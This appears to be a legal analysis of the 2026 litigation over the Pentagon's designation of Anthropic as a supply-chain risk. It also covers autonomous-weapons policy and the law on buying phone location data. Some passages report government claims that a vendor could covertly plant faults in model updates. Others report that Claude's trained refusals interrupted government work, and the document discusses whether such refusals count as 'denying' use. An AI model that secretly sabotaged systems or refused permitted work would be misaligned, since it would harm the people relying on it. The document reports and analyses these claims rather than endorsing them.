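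The remaining concern was future models. At a hearing before Lin, Justice Department lawyers argued that AI models are "so staggeringly enormous and opaque" that the Pentagon cannot evaluate them as it would hardware, according to NPR's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). The argument is serious because testers see only a sample of a model's behavior. Lin answered that the government had offered no evidence that its tests would miss a planted fault, and that the Pentagon decides when to put a new model into service. The Pentagon had started an audit of Anthropic's existing technology for malicious intrusions, and its lawyers didn't claim that the audit had found any.

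The government's remaining reason was that it did not trust Anthropic, citing the company's public statements and an executive's question about a military operation. Lin held that such distrust could not make Anthropic an adversary under Section 3252. She read the statute as covering hidden acts such as hacking, whereas Anthropic had stated its terms openly. She reasoned that Anthropic's ability to slip an unwanted function into an update did not set it apart, because many suppliers of defense software could do the same. If hard bargaining or awkward questions were enough, a secretary could designate almost any supplier he found difficult.

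Government lawyers argued that Lin should defer to the Pentagon because predicting supply chain risks is part of its expertise. She accepted that judges owe the military deference on security, but thought even the greatest deference required some concrete reason to suspect covert sabotage.

The government had a better argument about subcontractors. The Pentagon can cancel its own agreement with Anthropic, but it also receives Claude inside other companies' products. Lin replied that Michael had not mentioned this problem in his memorandum, and that ordinary purchasing rules appear to address it. She cited, for example, a rule against subcontracts above $45,000 with companies that the government has barred from federal work. But that rule exempts commercial off-the-shelf products, which some versions of Claude may be, and the government would first have to bar Anthropic through the usual procedure.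 The Pentagon could also write a ban on Claude into each contract, which would be slower than a designation but wouldn't require calling Anthropic an adversary.

### Judge Lin on retaliation

The First Amendment bars the government from punishing people or companies for speaking about public matters. To win, Anthropic had to show that it had engaged in protected speech, that the government's measures would discourage an ordinary speaker, and that its speech was a substantial motive for those measures. The government could still win by proving that it would have taken the same measures if Anthropic had said nothing.

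Government lawyers argued that a dispute over contract terms involved no protected speech. Lin disagreed because Amodei had been arguing in public about how the government should use advanced AI, a matter of public concern even when it comes up in contract talks. The government did not dispute that the measures would discourage an ordinary person from speaking.

Lin judged the officials' motive mainly by what they had written. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and of "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael wrote in his memorandum that the risk had grown as the company acted in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Trump and Hegseth also announced the penalties on social media before the Pentagon had begun the formal process. Lin thought this sequence made little sense unless they wanted to make an example of the company.

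The government replied that the Pentagon would have reached the same conclusion if Anthropic had refused without public comment. Its lawyers pointed out that Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years, and that the Pentagon acted only after he turned down the contract term. Lin answered that the restrictions had been in place for two years without raising any recorded security concern. She also noted the government's later position that Anthropic might secretly alter a model whatever the contract allowed. If so, she reasoned, signing would not have spared the company the penalties, so its refusal to sign cannot fully explain them.

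The timing supports Lin's argument less than she suggests. Amodei refused in a public statement on February 26, so the February 27 announcements followed both the refusal and the speech. Michael's memorandum is stronger evidence, because he listed the publicity as a reason separate from the contract terms. But he also listed the terms, and the four-page memorandum doesn't show which reason he would have considered sufficient.

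Courts usually give the government more freedom when it acts as an employer or a customer. Under *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court case, courts weigh the speaker's rights against the government's need to run its operations. Lin held that this looser test did not apply, because a ban across all agencies and a boycott by every defense contractor went far beyond ending a contract. She added that Anthropic would win under that test anyway. When she asked the government's lawyer whether officials could end a contract solely to stop criticism of the president, the lawyer would not answer yes or no.

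### Judge Lin on notice and missing steps

Anthropic also won under the Fifth Amendment, which requires due process, or fair procedure, before the government takes away certain interests. Harm to a company's reputation does not trigger this requirement by itself, but it can when the company also loses a legal right. In *Wisconsin v. Constantineau* (1971), the Supreme Court applied this principle to a law that let officials publicly list people as excessive drinkers and barred shops from selling them liquor. Lin found a similar combination here because officials had labeled Anthropic an adversary and taken away its right to compete for federal work.

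She also relied on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the D.C. Circuit had decided nine days earlier. That case concerned the Pentagon's listing of a Chinese sensor maker as a "Chinese military company". The court required the government to give such a company notice, the unclassified evidence and a chance to reply before labeling it a security risk, unless officials could show a particular need for urgency. Lin saw no reason to treat a supply chain designation differently.

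Trump and Hegseth announced the bans without first letting Anthropic answer the security allegations, and the company learned the factual basis for those allegations only after it sued. Lin found no emergency that would justify this, because the Pentagon controls when it deploys a new Claude model. Advance notice might also have changed the result, since Anthropic could have explained that it had no access to deployed models, which would have ruled out the main danger Michael described.

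Hegseth also failed to follow the procedure in Section 3252. He had to determine in writing that less intrusive measures were not reasonably available, and then tell Congress which ones he had considered. He made the required written statement, but Lin found no analysis behind it. His six identical letters to congressional committees did not discuss any alternatives.

Pentagon regulations call for a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote the assessment instead, while negotiating with Anthropic. He said that reorganizations in 2025 had given his office responsibility for supply chain risks from AI, but did not say anyone had amended the regulation. The government called these errors harmless. Lin rejected that argument because the missing steps were central to the decision, and Hegseth might have decided differently with fuller information.

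Finally, Lin concluded that the Pentagon's stated reasons looked like a pretext. Michael produced his memorandum one business day after Hegseth publicly ordered the designation. The only earlier supporting document was a preliminary report by an outside vendor, dated two days after Hegseth first threatened Anthropic, and it contained no evidence of the risks Michael described.

These findings did not entitle Anthropic to the military's business. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is "undisputedly free to select the AI vendor of its choice". She also rejected the company's claim that Trump had exceeded his constitutional powers by telling agencies to stop using Claude. A president might therefore be able to issue a similar order for reasons unrelated to a company's speech.

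### The D.C. Circuit's ruling

When Judges Henderson, Katsas and Rao first considered the case in April, they refused to suspend the FASCSA designation. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduced the order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, the judges described Anthropic's likely loss as a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company". They weighed that loss against the danger of judges managing how the Pentagon obtains AI during a war. The order decided only whether the designation would stay in force while the case continued.

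The panel seemed divided at the May 19 hearing. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas said Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box", while Henderson criticized Hegseth's decision.

Anthropic argued that Congress meant FASCSA for hostile states and other bad actors, so a supplier must have some ill intent to qualify as a supply chain risk. Katsas, joined by Rao, rejected that reading. He took "manipulate" to mean skillfully arranging, operating or controlling something, and "deny" to mean declining to grant or allow it. Neither definition requires malice or secrecy. The test was therefore "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", as quoted in CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026). CCIA, a technology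 trade association, had joined a brief supporting Anthropic and strongly criticizes the result.

The wording of FASCSA gives Katsas's reading some support. Congress wrote "any person" in FASCSA, several years after writing "an adversary" in Section 3252, and it applied "maliciously" to only one of the listed acts. The reading also makes military sense, because a commander whose targeting system stops working during an attack has lost it whether the cause was a spy or a developer's moral objection.

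However, Katsas's definition of "manipulate" is very broad. It covers skillfully arranging a product, which every developer does, and training a model consists almost entirely of this. The limits have to come from the rest of the statute, which requires that the arrangement threaten to deny or disrupt the product's use and that the secretary find that excluding the supplier is necessary for national security.

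Training easily meets this definition once motive no longer matters. In the D.C. Circuit's opinion, Katsas wrote that Anthropic admits it "encodes restrictions into Claude" to prevent tasks it does not want the model to perform. The company controls Claude's design by training it, and if the trained model declines a request, the user has lost a function. The same can happen with each new version, so a military that upgrades takes on the risk again each time. A deployed model cannot change by itself, a fact that was very important to Lin but matters little under this approach.

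Anthropic's contractual restriction on autonomous weapons fits the definition less well, because it does not affect how Claude Gov runs. But Anthropic could train the next version to refuse uses the contract forbids, or decline to supply a new version. Katsas considered the contract and the training together.

The majority also rejected the due process claim. FASCSA normally requires notice and a chance to respond before a secretary acts. A secretary who finds an urgent security interest may delay notice but must give it as soon as practicable afterward. Anthropic received notice by email the day after Hegseth's determination, Bot Mutiny reported. Katsas held that the Pentagon met the constitutional standard because it promptly told the company what it had done and why, then gave it a fair opportunity to object.

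By June 4 the Pentagon had answered Anthropic's objections in a decision on reconsideration. Later that month the court combined a second petition from the company with the first, and Katsas and Rao denied both. A chance to respond after a decision is less useful than one before it, especially when the secretary has already publicly called the decision final. Still, notice was delayed by only a day, and the company had months to answer the government's reasons before the court ruled.

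The outcome is in tension with *Hesai*, which the same court had decided five weeks earlier. On August 19, a day after *Hesai*, Anthropic's lawyers sent the judges a newly issued decision as additional authority, very probably that one. The rulings might be consistent if the Pentagon had shown real urgency in Anthropic's case. That is difficult to argue when the military planned to keep using the product for up to six months, though it could have feared new deployments more than existing ones.

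In a simpler explanation than Lin's, Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing "a contract term that the Department deemed essential", not for supporting more government regulation of AI. If he is right, the First Amendment claim fails, because a buyer may reject a seller that won't accept its terms.

### Judge Henderson's dissent

Henderson's dissent dealt entirely with what FASCSA covers. She applied the same rules for reading statutes as the majority, considered the legislative history, and concluded that Congress was concerned with "nefarious actors". In her view, a supply chain risk involves "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". Anthropic had put its restrictions in a contract and argued about them openly for months.

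The statute's list of acts also gives her reading some support. Courts often interpret a general phrase at the end of a list in light of the specific items before it. Sabotage and maliciously adding a function both involve bad intent, and in that context "extract data" sounds like theft. "Otherwise manipulate" would then cover other kinds of harmful tampering, but not a company's ordinary choices about its own product.

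Henderson also worried that under the majority's "sterilized definition," a contractor would pose "not only a risk but a certainty" of manipulation whenever it was willing and able to enforce restrictions that the Pentagon considered unreasonable. For example, a company might license mapping software to the Pentagon for 500 users and design the program to lock out the 501st. Because the company controls its product and denies someone the use of it, the lockout could meet the majority's definition even though the signed license provides for it.

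The Pentagon would be unlikely to designate a company over a user limit. The secretary would still have to find that exclusion was necessary for national security and that no milder measure would work. But when judges defer to him on those findings, as the majority did, a supplier has little protection if he uses the power in a contract dispute. CCIA argues that the ruling has turned a safeguard against foreign espionage into a way to pressure federal suppliers.

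Open threats are a problem for Henderson's approach. A vendor that announced it would disable its software in a war it opposed would not be deceiving anyone, yet the Pentagon would have every reason to remove the product at once. The word "sabotage" probably covers that case, unless courts require deception. If they did, the Pentagon could still stop buying from the vendor, but it would lose this means of keeping the vendor out of other companies' contracts.

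### Disagreements about law and about facts

Much of the conflict between the two rulings comes from differences between the statutes. Lin had to decide whether Anthropic was an adversary under Section 3252, while Katsas applied FASCSA, which did not require him to decide that. If they had exchanged cases, Lin might have found that the company met the definition in FASCSA, and Katsas might have found that it fell outside Section 3252.

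The two courts also reviewed different measures. Lin had to consider Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on contractors doing any business with Anthropic. Government lawyers conceded that the ban had no basis in the statute. Katsas considered only whether the Pentagon could exclude Claude from its own supply chain. The order and the ban are easier to see as punishment than the exclusion, which looks more like a purchasing decision.

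The constitutional questions in the two cases overlap more. Hegseth based both designations on the same determination of March 3, and both courts found the Pentagon's reasons mainly in Michael's memorandum. The judges disagreed partly over how far to trust those reasons. CCIA quotes the majority as giving the Pentagon "more deference" on "assessments of national security", while Lin wanted evidence that the asserted danger was real.

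Katsas and Lin also interpreted some of the same events differently. Katsas wrote that Anthropic's restrictions had more than once stopped Claude from doing work for government users. Lin examined the refusals at the Centers for Disease Control and saw an ordinary product problem that the company had helped to fix. These views are compatible because a refusal can interrupt government work without malice, and only Lin had to consider malice.

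The judges' accounts of the military operation are harder to reconcile. Katsas wrote that a contract dispute had left the Pentagon uncertain whether Claude would work as intended. But Lin found that Amodei had told the Pentagon before the ban that Anthropic did not object to Claude's use in that operation. His assurance should have ended the uncertainty about that operation, though officers could still be uncertain about later ones.

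The judges also differed on less drastic alternatives. Lin found no sign that Hegseth had considered any. Katsas accepted that Hegseth could prefer a complete break to sorting through every use of Claude. That preference is an understandable reason to reject alternatives, but Lin's complaint was that nobody had recorded any such reasoning at the time.

The rulings conflict most directly over motive. The best evidence for Katsas's view is the February 24 meeting, when Hegseth threatened to designate Anthropic if it did not accept the contract term but did not demand that it stop talking to the press. The best evidence for Lin's view is Michael's memorandum, in which he cited Anthropic's publicity as a reason for concluding that the risk had become unacceptable.

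Katsas contrasts a refused contract term with support for AI regulation, but he also leaves out a third possibility, that the Pentagon punished Anthropic for publicizing the dispute, which is the speech Lin focused on. Her account is more convincing for the February 27 announcements, which were much broader than any purchasing need and full of complaints about the company's attitude. The refusal alone could plausibly explain the narrower FASCSA designation, though the memorandum makes it hard to believe that the publicity had no influence.

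### What a defense contractor can do with Claude now

Under Lin's ruling, a defense contractor can use Claude in its own accounting office or for civilian customers. She set aside Hegseth's ban on commercial dealings and the Section 3252 designation, and approved a permanent injunction that also stops agencies from carrying out Trump's order. She considered the injunction necessary partly because the government had never withdrawn Hegseth's ban, despite conceding that he lacked the authority to impose it. She refused to delay the injunction for a week because the government had complied with her earlier one for five months without identifying any harm.

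The FASCSA designation still applies because only the D.C. Circuit can review it. It allows the Pentagon to refuse contracts with Anthropic and to bar subcontracts that use the company for Pentagon work. A contractor that builds Claude into intelligence software for the Pentagon would therefore have to remove it.

The rules are less clear for a contractor that uses Claude as a tool, for example to write code for a Pentagon system, but doesn't deliver the model with the code. In the California case, Justice Department lawyers said the Section 3252 designation would not forbid this if the contractor used Claude under a general license. They also said it would not apply to a project on which Anthropic was not a formal subcontractor, according to Wiley Connect's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But they said the Pentagon could prohibit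 such use by other means.

These statements concerned the designation that Lin has since set aside, so a contractor cannot safely assume that the same exceptions apply under FASCSA. After the September ruling, lawyers at Blank Rome suggested that contractors assess whether to eliminate Anthropic's products entirely (as summarized in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*). Neither ruling requires contractors to do so, but a company with mixed military and civilian work might find it simpler than proving which projects had used Claude.

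The majority's definition also matters to other vendors because every FASCSA challenge goes to the D.C. Circuit, so the court's reading applies nationwide unless the full court or the Supreme Court changes it. A developer that trains its models to refuse some requests could meet that definition even after signing an "any lawful use" clause, because the clause does not remove the refusals.

### The remaining appeals

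On October 13, Anthropic asked all the active judges of the D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. Before the panel ruled, former defense secretary Leon Panetta and a group of former senior national security officials had filed briefs supporting the company. The petition appeared undecided on November 20, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the full court would likely take the case. Morse pointed to three major cases since 2018 in which the court had reversed rulings that favored the executive branch. Those cases show that the judges are willing to do so, but the odds of a rehearing also depend on how many similar rulings they let stand.

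If the full court agrees with Henderson, it can rule for Anthropic on the definition alone, without resolving the dispute about motive. It could instead accept the majority's definition but find the notice inadequate. In *Hesai*, the court found only procedural errors and sent the listing back to the Pentagon without canceling it, so Anthropic could win on notice and still be excluded. A decision to rehear the case would not by itself suspend the designation.

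On April 2 the government appealed Lin's preliminary injunction to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California (No. 26-2011), but it did not seek an emergency suspension of the injunction. Both sides later agreed to pause the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled, which it did in September. Because Lin has since issued a final decision, the government would normally need a separate appeal to contest her findings of August 27.

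The Ninth Circuit does not have to follow Katsas on the First Amendment. If it upheld Lin's finding of retaliation and the September ruling also stood, two appeals courts would disagree about why the Pentagon excluded the same company on the same day. The Supreme Court sometimes takes cases to resolve such conflicts, but it might decline this one because the courts were applying different statutes to different measures.

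## What the law permits when a contract allows any lawful use

None of the pending appeals will decide which military uses of AI are lawful. An "any lawful use" clause makes that question more important, because the law must then set the limits that the vendor's restrictions used to set. In February, Pentagon spokesperson Sean Parnell denied wanting either of the forbidden uses and said that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal.

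Parnell's claim about the law covered only surveillance. No US statute specifically bans autonomous weapons, and Pentagon policy allows them under certain conditions.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in November 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that can choose and attack targets on its own after someone activates it. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen.

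If an officer approves an attack on a particular group of ten vehicles and the software decides when to fire at each, the directive treats the weapon as semi-autonomous. A drone sent to destroy any tank of a certain model is autonomous, because a tank model is a general class rather than a particular group.

Both kinds of weapon must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", but it lists some practical requirements. The weapon must work in realistic conditions against an enemy who is trying to defeat it. It must finish an attack within the time and area the commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask for more input. Operators need training, a display they can understand and clear procedures for switching functions off.

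None of this requires a person to approve each target. Horowitz (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, called it a myth that such approval is required, and also a myth that the directive bans some or all autonomous weapons. He worked on the directive's 2023 revision, so he is a good guide to what its drafters meant.

A commander can instead exercise judgment in advance, by choosing the weapon, the type of target, the area and the time limit. Suppose he sends 20 drones to destroy any air defense launcher they find in an uninhabited stretch of desert within two hours. The directive could allow this, but Anthropic's restriction would forbid Claude to control the drones, because nobody decides on each attack. The Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* interprets the standard fairly strictly, requiring that people be able to understand, intervene in and override the system, but people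 could have the ability to stop an attack without having decided to make it.

### Reviews, exemptions and waivers

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research and engineering joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic, is the under secretary for research and engineering, so he must approve such a weapon before the Pentagon formally develops it.

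The reviewers check that the design allows for human judgment, keeps attacks within the intended time and area, and accounts for risks to bystanders. They also look at test results or test plans, protection against tampering, and a legal review.

Semi-autonomous weapons don't need this approval. Neither do supervised systems that defend bases, ships or vehicles against incoming attacks, provided they fire at objects such as missiles and not at people. Autonomous systems that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment are also exempt.

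The deputy secretary can also waive the senior reviews "in cases of urgent military need". A waiver would not remove the general standard of human judgment or the duty to conduct a legal review, which appear elsewhere in the directive. But the senior officials who normally check for compliance would no longer have to. Congress has since required the defense secretary to give notice of these waivers, in section 1061 of the defense act for fiscal 2026. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, reproduces the provision.

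The public knows little about how often the Pentagon approves or rejects weapons under its autonomous weapons directive, or waives the directive's requirements. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive and to which weapons.

The directive also excludes cyber operations, mines and systems that are not themselves weapons. The last exclusion matters most for companies like Anthropic. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* notes that the Pentagon is not publicly known to use Claude, or any other leading model, inside an autonomous weapon. The reported use of Claude was in Maven, which helps people find and rank targets. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that officials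 still think of an autonomous weapon as a drone or a munition, although the software directing it may choose what to strike. The paper's proposed definition would cover that software once it could select and attack targets without a person.

### A policy the Pentagon can rewrite

As Rosen points out, the directive is internal policy, not a statute. The Pentagon can therefore change it without asking Congress. A use could also violate the directive without violating the law, which is a problem for a vendor that has signed an "any lawful use" clause. A commander who ignored the directive might face discipline, but the vendor would have trouble showing a breach of contract unless the contract also required compliance with Pentagon policy.

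President Trump ordered a revision of the directive on June 5, 2026. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to complete it and required annual reviews after that. Trump wanted the new version to ensure "the deliberate adoption of AI systems that respect the chain of command". In the same memorandum, he told agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment.

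Senator Gallego (2026), an Arizona Democrat, doubted that 90 days was enough. In a letter that month, he asked the Pentagon how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from killing American troops. He also warned that an adversary might manipulate a hastily fielded system into causing an incident, hoping the host country would then restrict American access to its bases or airspace. In July, Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* favored tightening the existing definitions over replacing them, because people routinely confuse terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised".

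The Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version by early December 2026. It may have missed the deadline or issued a revision without releasing it. The 2023 text is therefore the best public guide to the policy, but it might no longer be in force.

The Pentagon is preparing to use many more of these weapons. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to have a new command, combining the military's scattered drone programs, in initial operation by October 1, 2027. Such a command will probably want faster reviews. The Senate's pending defense bill would put some of the directive's testing rules into law, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. That would make those rules harder to drop.

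### The law of armed conflict

The law of armed conflict applies whatever the directive says. Attackers must distinguish military targets from civilians and take feasible precautions to spare civilians. They may not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The United States has not ratified the 1977 treaty that sets out many of these rules in detail, but it accepts the core principles as binding. It has not joined any treaty that specifically bans autonomous weapons.

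The Pentagon's law of war manual places these duties on people, not on weapons. A commander must therefore judge before launch whether using a weapon would be lawful in the place he is sending it. The 20 drones might pass that test in the desert but fail it in a city where delivery trucks look like missile launchers. A weapon that nobody can aim at a specific military target is unlawful everywhere.

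This overlaps with Amodei's argument about reliability. If Claude often mistook trucks for launchers, the law would forbid using it to control weapons near civilians, and an "any lawful use" clause would not change that. But the law sets no maximum error rate. The legal test is what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. If the commander reasonably thinks a model is reliable enough and its developer disagrees, the clause lets the commander go ahead.

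The government can fairly reply that commanders have always made such judgments about missiles and mines and can face prosecution for war crimes. Critics think the existing rules leave too much undecided when a machine chooses the target. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants new rules banning autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or designed to attack people. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the current directive an inadequate response to the ethical, legal and security concerns.

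### A million phones

Parnell's statement that mass surveillance of Americans is illegal is harder to test, because no single US law bans "mass surveillance" under that name. Whether surveillance is legal depends on what the government collects, where it gets the information and what it does with it.

Suppose a Pentagon intelligence agency buys a month of location records from a data broker, covering a million phones in the United States. The broker got the records from ordinary apps, such as weather services and games. Each record gives a device number, a place and a time, but no name. The agency then uses a model to identify each phone's owner and build a profile of their movements. Five rules are relevant here.

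| Rule | What it covers | Buying the records | Building the profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth Amendment | Unreasonable searches and seizures | Unsettled | Unsettled, with a stronger case for requiring a warrant |
| Electronic Communications Privacy Act (1986) | Phone and internet companies' disclosure of customer records | Forbids a sale by a phone company; usually permits one by a broker | Does not address |
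| Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (1978) | Interception inside the country for intelligence purposes, and orders for companies' records | Probably permits | Does not address |
| Executive Order 12333 (1981) | Intelligence agencies' handling of information about Americans | Permits for an authorized purpose, with internal approval | Permits on similar conditions |
| Privacy Act (1974) | Federal records about citizens and permanent residents | Mostly permits | Forbids some records of political and religious activity, with exceptions |

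The constitutional question depends on *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). Investigators had obtained 127 days of a robbery suspect's location records from phone companies, using a court order that required less evidence than a warrant. The Supreme Court held 5–4 that obtaining the records was a search and that the government generally needed a warrant. Earlier cases had usually denied protection to information that people share with a company. The majority thought phone location records were different because people carry their phones almost everywhere and the records can reveal their family, political and religious ties.

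Chief Justice John Roberts called the decision narrow. He did not decide how the rule applies to other business records that happen to reveal someone's location, or to collection techniques involving foreign affairs or national security, and the example involves both.

Pentagon officials have read *Carpenter* as not requiring a warrant to buy commercially available data. The Defense Intelligence Agency took this position in a January 2021 memorandum to Senator Ron Wyden. The reasoning is that the government compels nobody when it buys on the open market. Phone owners have agreed to an app's terms, and a hedge fund or a foreign government could buy the same records. On this view, the Pentagon should not need a judge's permission when other customers do not.

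Wyden and other critics reply that the Court was worried about the record of a person's life, and that this record is just as revealing when the government buys it. Few people who agree to share their location with a weather app expect it to reach an intelligence agency. Unlike a hedge fund that buys the same data, the government can also arrest people.

The critics have a stronger argument about the profiles than about the purchase of the records. In 2021 the federal appeals court for Maryland, Virginia and three neighboring states ruled against a Baltimore program in which planes photographed most of the city by day. Although the police had not compelled anyone to hand over records, the court found that using the stored images to reconstruct people's movements was a search, because it could reveal their habits and associations. Using a model to turn a million phones' records into profiles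 is similar, though the government could answer that Baltimore collected its images itself rather than buying them.

The two surveillance statutes leave a gap for data brokers. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act stops a phone company from simply selling customers' records to the government, but it generally doesn't cover a broker that gets similar data from apps. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) makes it a crime for officials to intercept communications inside the country for intelligence purposes without following the procedures Congress set. In 2015 Congress also stopped agencies from using FISA orders to obtain Americans' phone records in bulk. An agency therefore cannot use FISA to order a phone company to hand over a million records, but it can probably buy much the same information from a broker.

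President Reagan's Executive Order 12333 puts more conditions on the agency. Intelligence agencies may collect information about Americans only for listed purposes, such as foreign intelligence, and under procedures the attorney general has approved. They must also use the least intrusive technique feasible. The agency would need a reason for collecting information about these million phones, such as finding foreign agents who had visited military bases.

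Under the Pentagon's 2016 manual of procedures, information that anyone can buy counts as publicly available, which makes it much easier to collect. But if the collection is unusually large or sensitive, the head of the agency or a delegate must decide whether to authorize it and whether it needs extra safeguards. Collecting data from a million phones would very likely trigger that rule, so the agency would need a senior official's permission but not a judge's.

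Such internal rules can limit how agencies use data. The Defense Intelligence Agency told Wyden that it kept American location data in a separate database and had allowed staff to search it only five times in two and a half years. That is far more limited than profiling a million people. But a president can amend the order, and officials can revise the procedures under it.

The Privacy Act comes closest to forbidding part of the plan. It generally bars agencies from keeping records of how people exercise their First Amendment rights, and a movement profile could show visits to a mosque, a union hall or a protest. The Act makes exceptions for records that a statute authorizes and for authorized law enforcement, which some courts have read broadly. The agency could reduce the legal risk by telling the model to leave out such places, but it would still have a million profiles.

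Trump's June memorandum adds little to these rules. It bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", so it does not restrict lawful, authorized surveillance. It also replaced President Biden's 2024 memorandum and rescinded the accompanying guidance, which had forbidden national security agencies to use AI to track people solely because they exercised their constitutional rights. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the privacy group EPIC accused the new memorandum of paying "lip service" to rights and privacy law. Trump wrote that commanders and agency heads remain accountable for protecting civil liberties, but the memorandum gives nobody a right to enforce that in court.

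### How much work the profiles once took

These rules developed when cost prevented most surveillance on this scale. The estimate of 4,000 analysts working for a year assumes that each works 2,000 hours and spends eight hours on each phone. In that time, the analyst would find the owner's home and workplace, list regular stops and note which other phones were often nearby. Even a rushed two-hour profile of each phone would take 1,000 analysts a year.

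Before phones recorded people's locations, tracking a million people for a month was impractical. Two officers following one person around the clock for 30 days would work a combined 1,440 hours. Following a million people would take 1.44 billion hours, a year's work for 720,000 officers.

If a model needed one minute per profile and the agency ran 1,000 copies at once, the job would take about 17 hours. An analyst who spent 15 minutes checking each of 10,000 sample profiles would need another 2,500 hours, or about 15 months. These figures are only illustrative, and not all of the savings would come from language models. Ordinary software could already find a phone's likely home and workplace. A language model would help more with linking the phone to other records and interpreting the result.

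In *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, Justice Samuel Alito wrote that before computers, the greatest protections of privacy were "neither constitutional nor statutory, but practical." His observation supports Amodei's claim that the law has not caught up with AI, but it doesn't make the profiles illegal, because none of the five rules sets a limit based on how cheap the work has become.

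### Where "lawful" and Anthropic's limits differ

Parnell was right about some forms of mass surveillance. If the Pentagon secretly intercepted a million Americans' calls without court orders, it would violate both FISA and Anthropic's restriction, and the officials responsible could go to prison, a penalty no vendor can impose. The law and the weapons restriction would also both forbid releasing a Claude-controlled weapon in a city if the weapon could not tell soldiers from civilians.

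The law is sometimes stricter than Anthropic's two limits. Tapping one American's phone without the required court order is illegal, but it isn't mass surveillance. An officer who knowingly approves a strike on a working hospital that the enemy is not using commits a war crime, even though a person made the decision. An "any lawful use" clause excludes both acts, but the two limits alone would not.

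Anthropic's limits forbid more than the law does in the desert example, and very probably in the phone example. The government sees this as a good reason to drop them. Congress has regulated interception closely and has not banned these purchases, and the Pentagon has its own review process for autonomous weapons. In the government's view, a vendor that adds further limits is replacing those choices with its own. Trump's memorandum goes further than the clause and directs agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of" an AI system on which the military depends.

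Critics object that the Pentagon would usually decide for itself what counts as lawful. *Brief of Amici Curiae FIRE et al* (2026), which five free speech, civil liberties and technology groups filed in support of Anthropic, described the Pentagon as demanding Claude for any purpose it "deems 'lawful.'" Who decides matters most when the law is unclear, as in the phone example, where the main constitutional question is unsettled and government lawyers have already answered it in the government's favor.

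Courts may get few chances to rule on whether such profiling is lawful. People who don't know that an agency has profiled them are unlikely to sue, and those who suspect it may not be able to prove it. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to a FISA program because the plaintiffs could not show that the government had intercepted their communications or was about to. A criminal defendant could challenge location evidence at trial only if prosecutors used it and disclosed where it came from. An agency that used the profiles only for intelligence work might never have to defend them before a judge.

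## What other developers accepted, and the clause for civilian agencies

OpenAI, xAI and Google each accepted a version of the phrase "all lawful purposes", which Anthropic had refused. OpenAI agreed on February 27, 2026, hours after Hegseth's post about Anthropic, to let the Pentagon use its models on classified networks on those terms. xAI signed as well, and Google followed in late April. Their other terms differ considerably. OpenAI wrote some limits into its contract and says it still controls its own filters, while Google agreed to help the government adjust Google's filters. xAI's models have no publicly known limits beyond the law.

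### OpenAI's contract language

OpenAI had already faced the same demand over GenAI.mil. The company spent months considering whether its employees would accept "all lawful uses" there, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). On February 9 it announced that ChatGPT would join the platform. The classified agreement came less than three weeks later, and Altman called it "definitely rushed" (quoted in The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, 2026).

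OpenAI posted *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) a day after the deal. It includes part of the contract and three "red lines" that rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

OpenAI's contract terms are narrower. One bars the model from "independently" directing autonomous weapons only where "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons could allow the 20 drones that hunt for missile launchers in an empty desert, so this term would probably add no restriction. Anthropic's restriction would forbid that use. The term on high-stakes decisions has the same weakness, because it covers only decisions that already need a person's approval.

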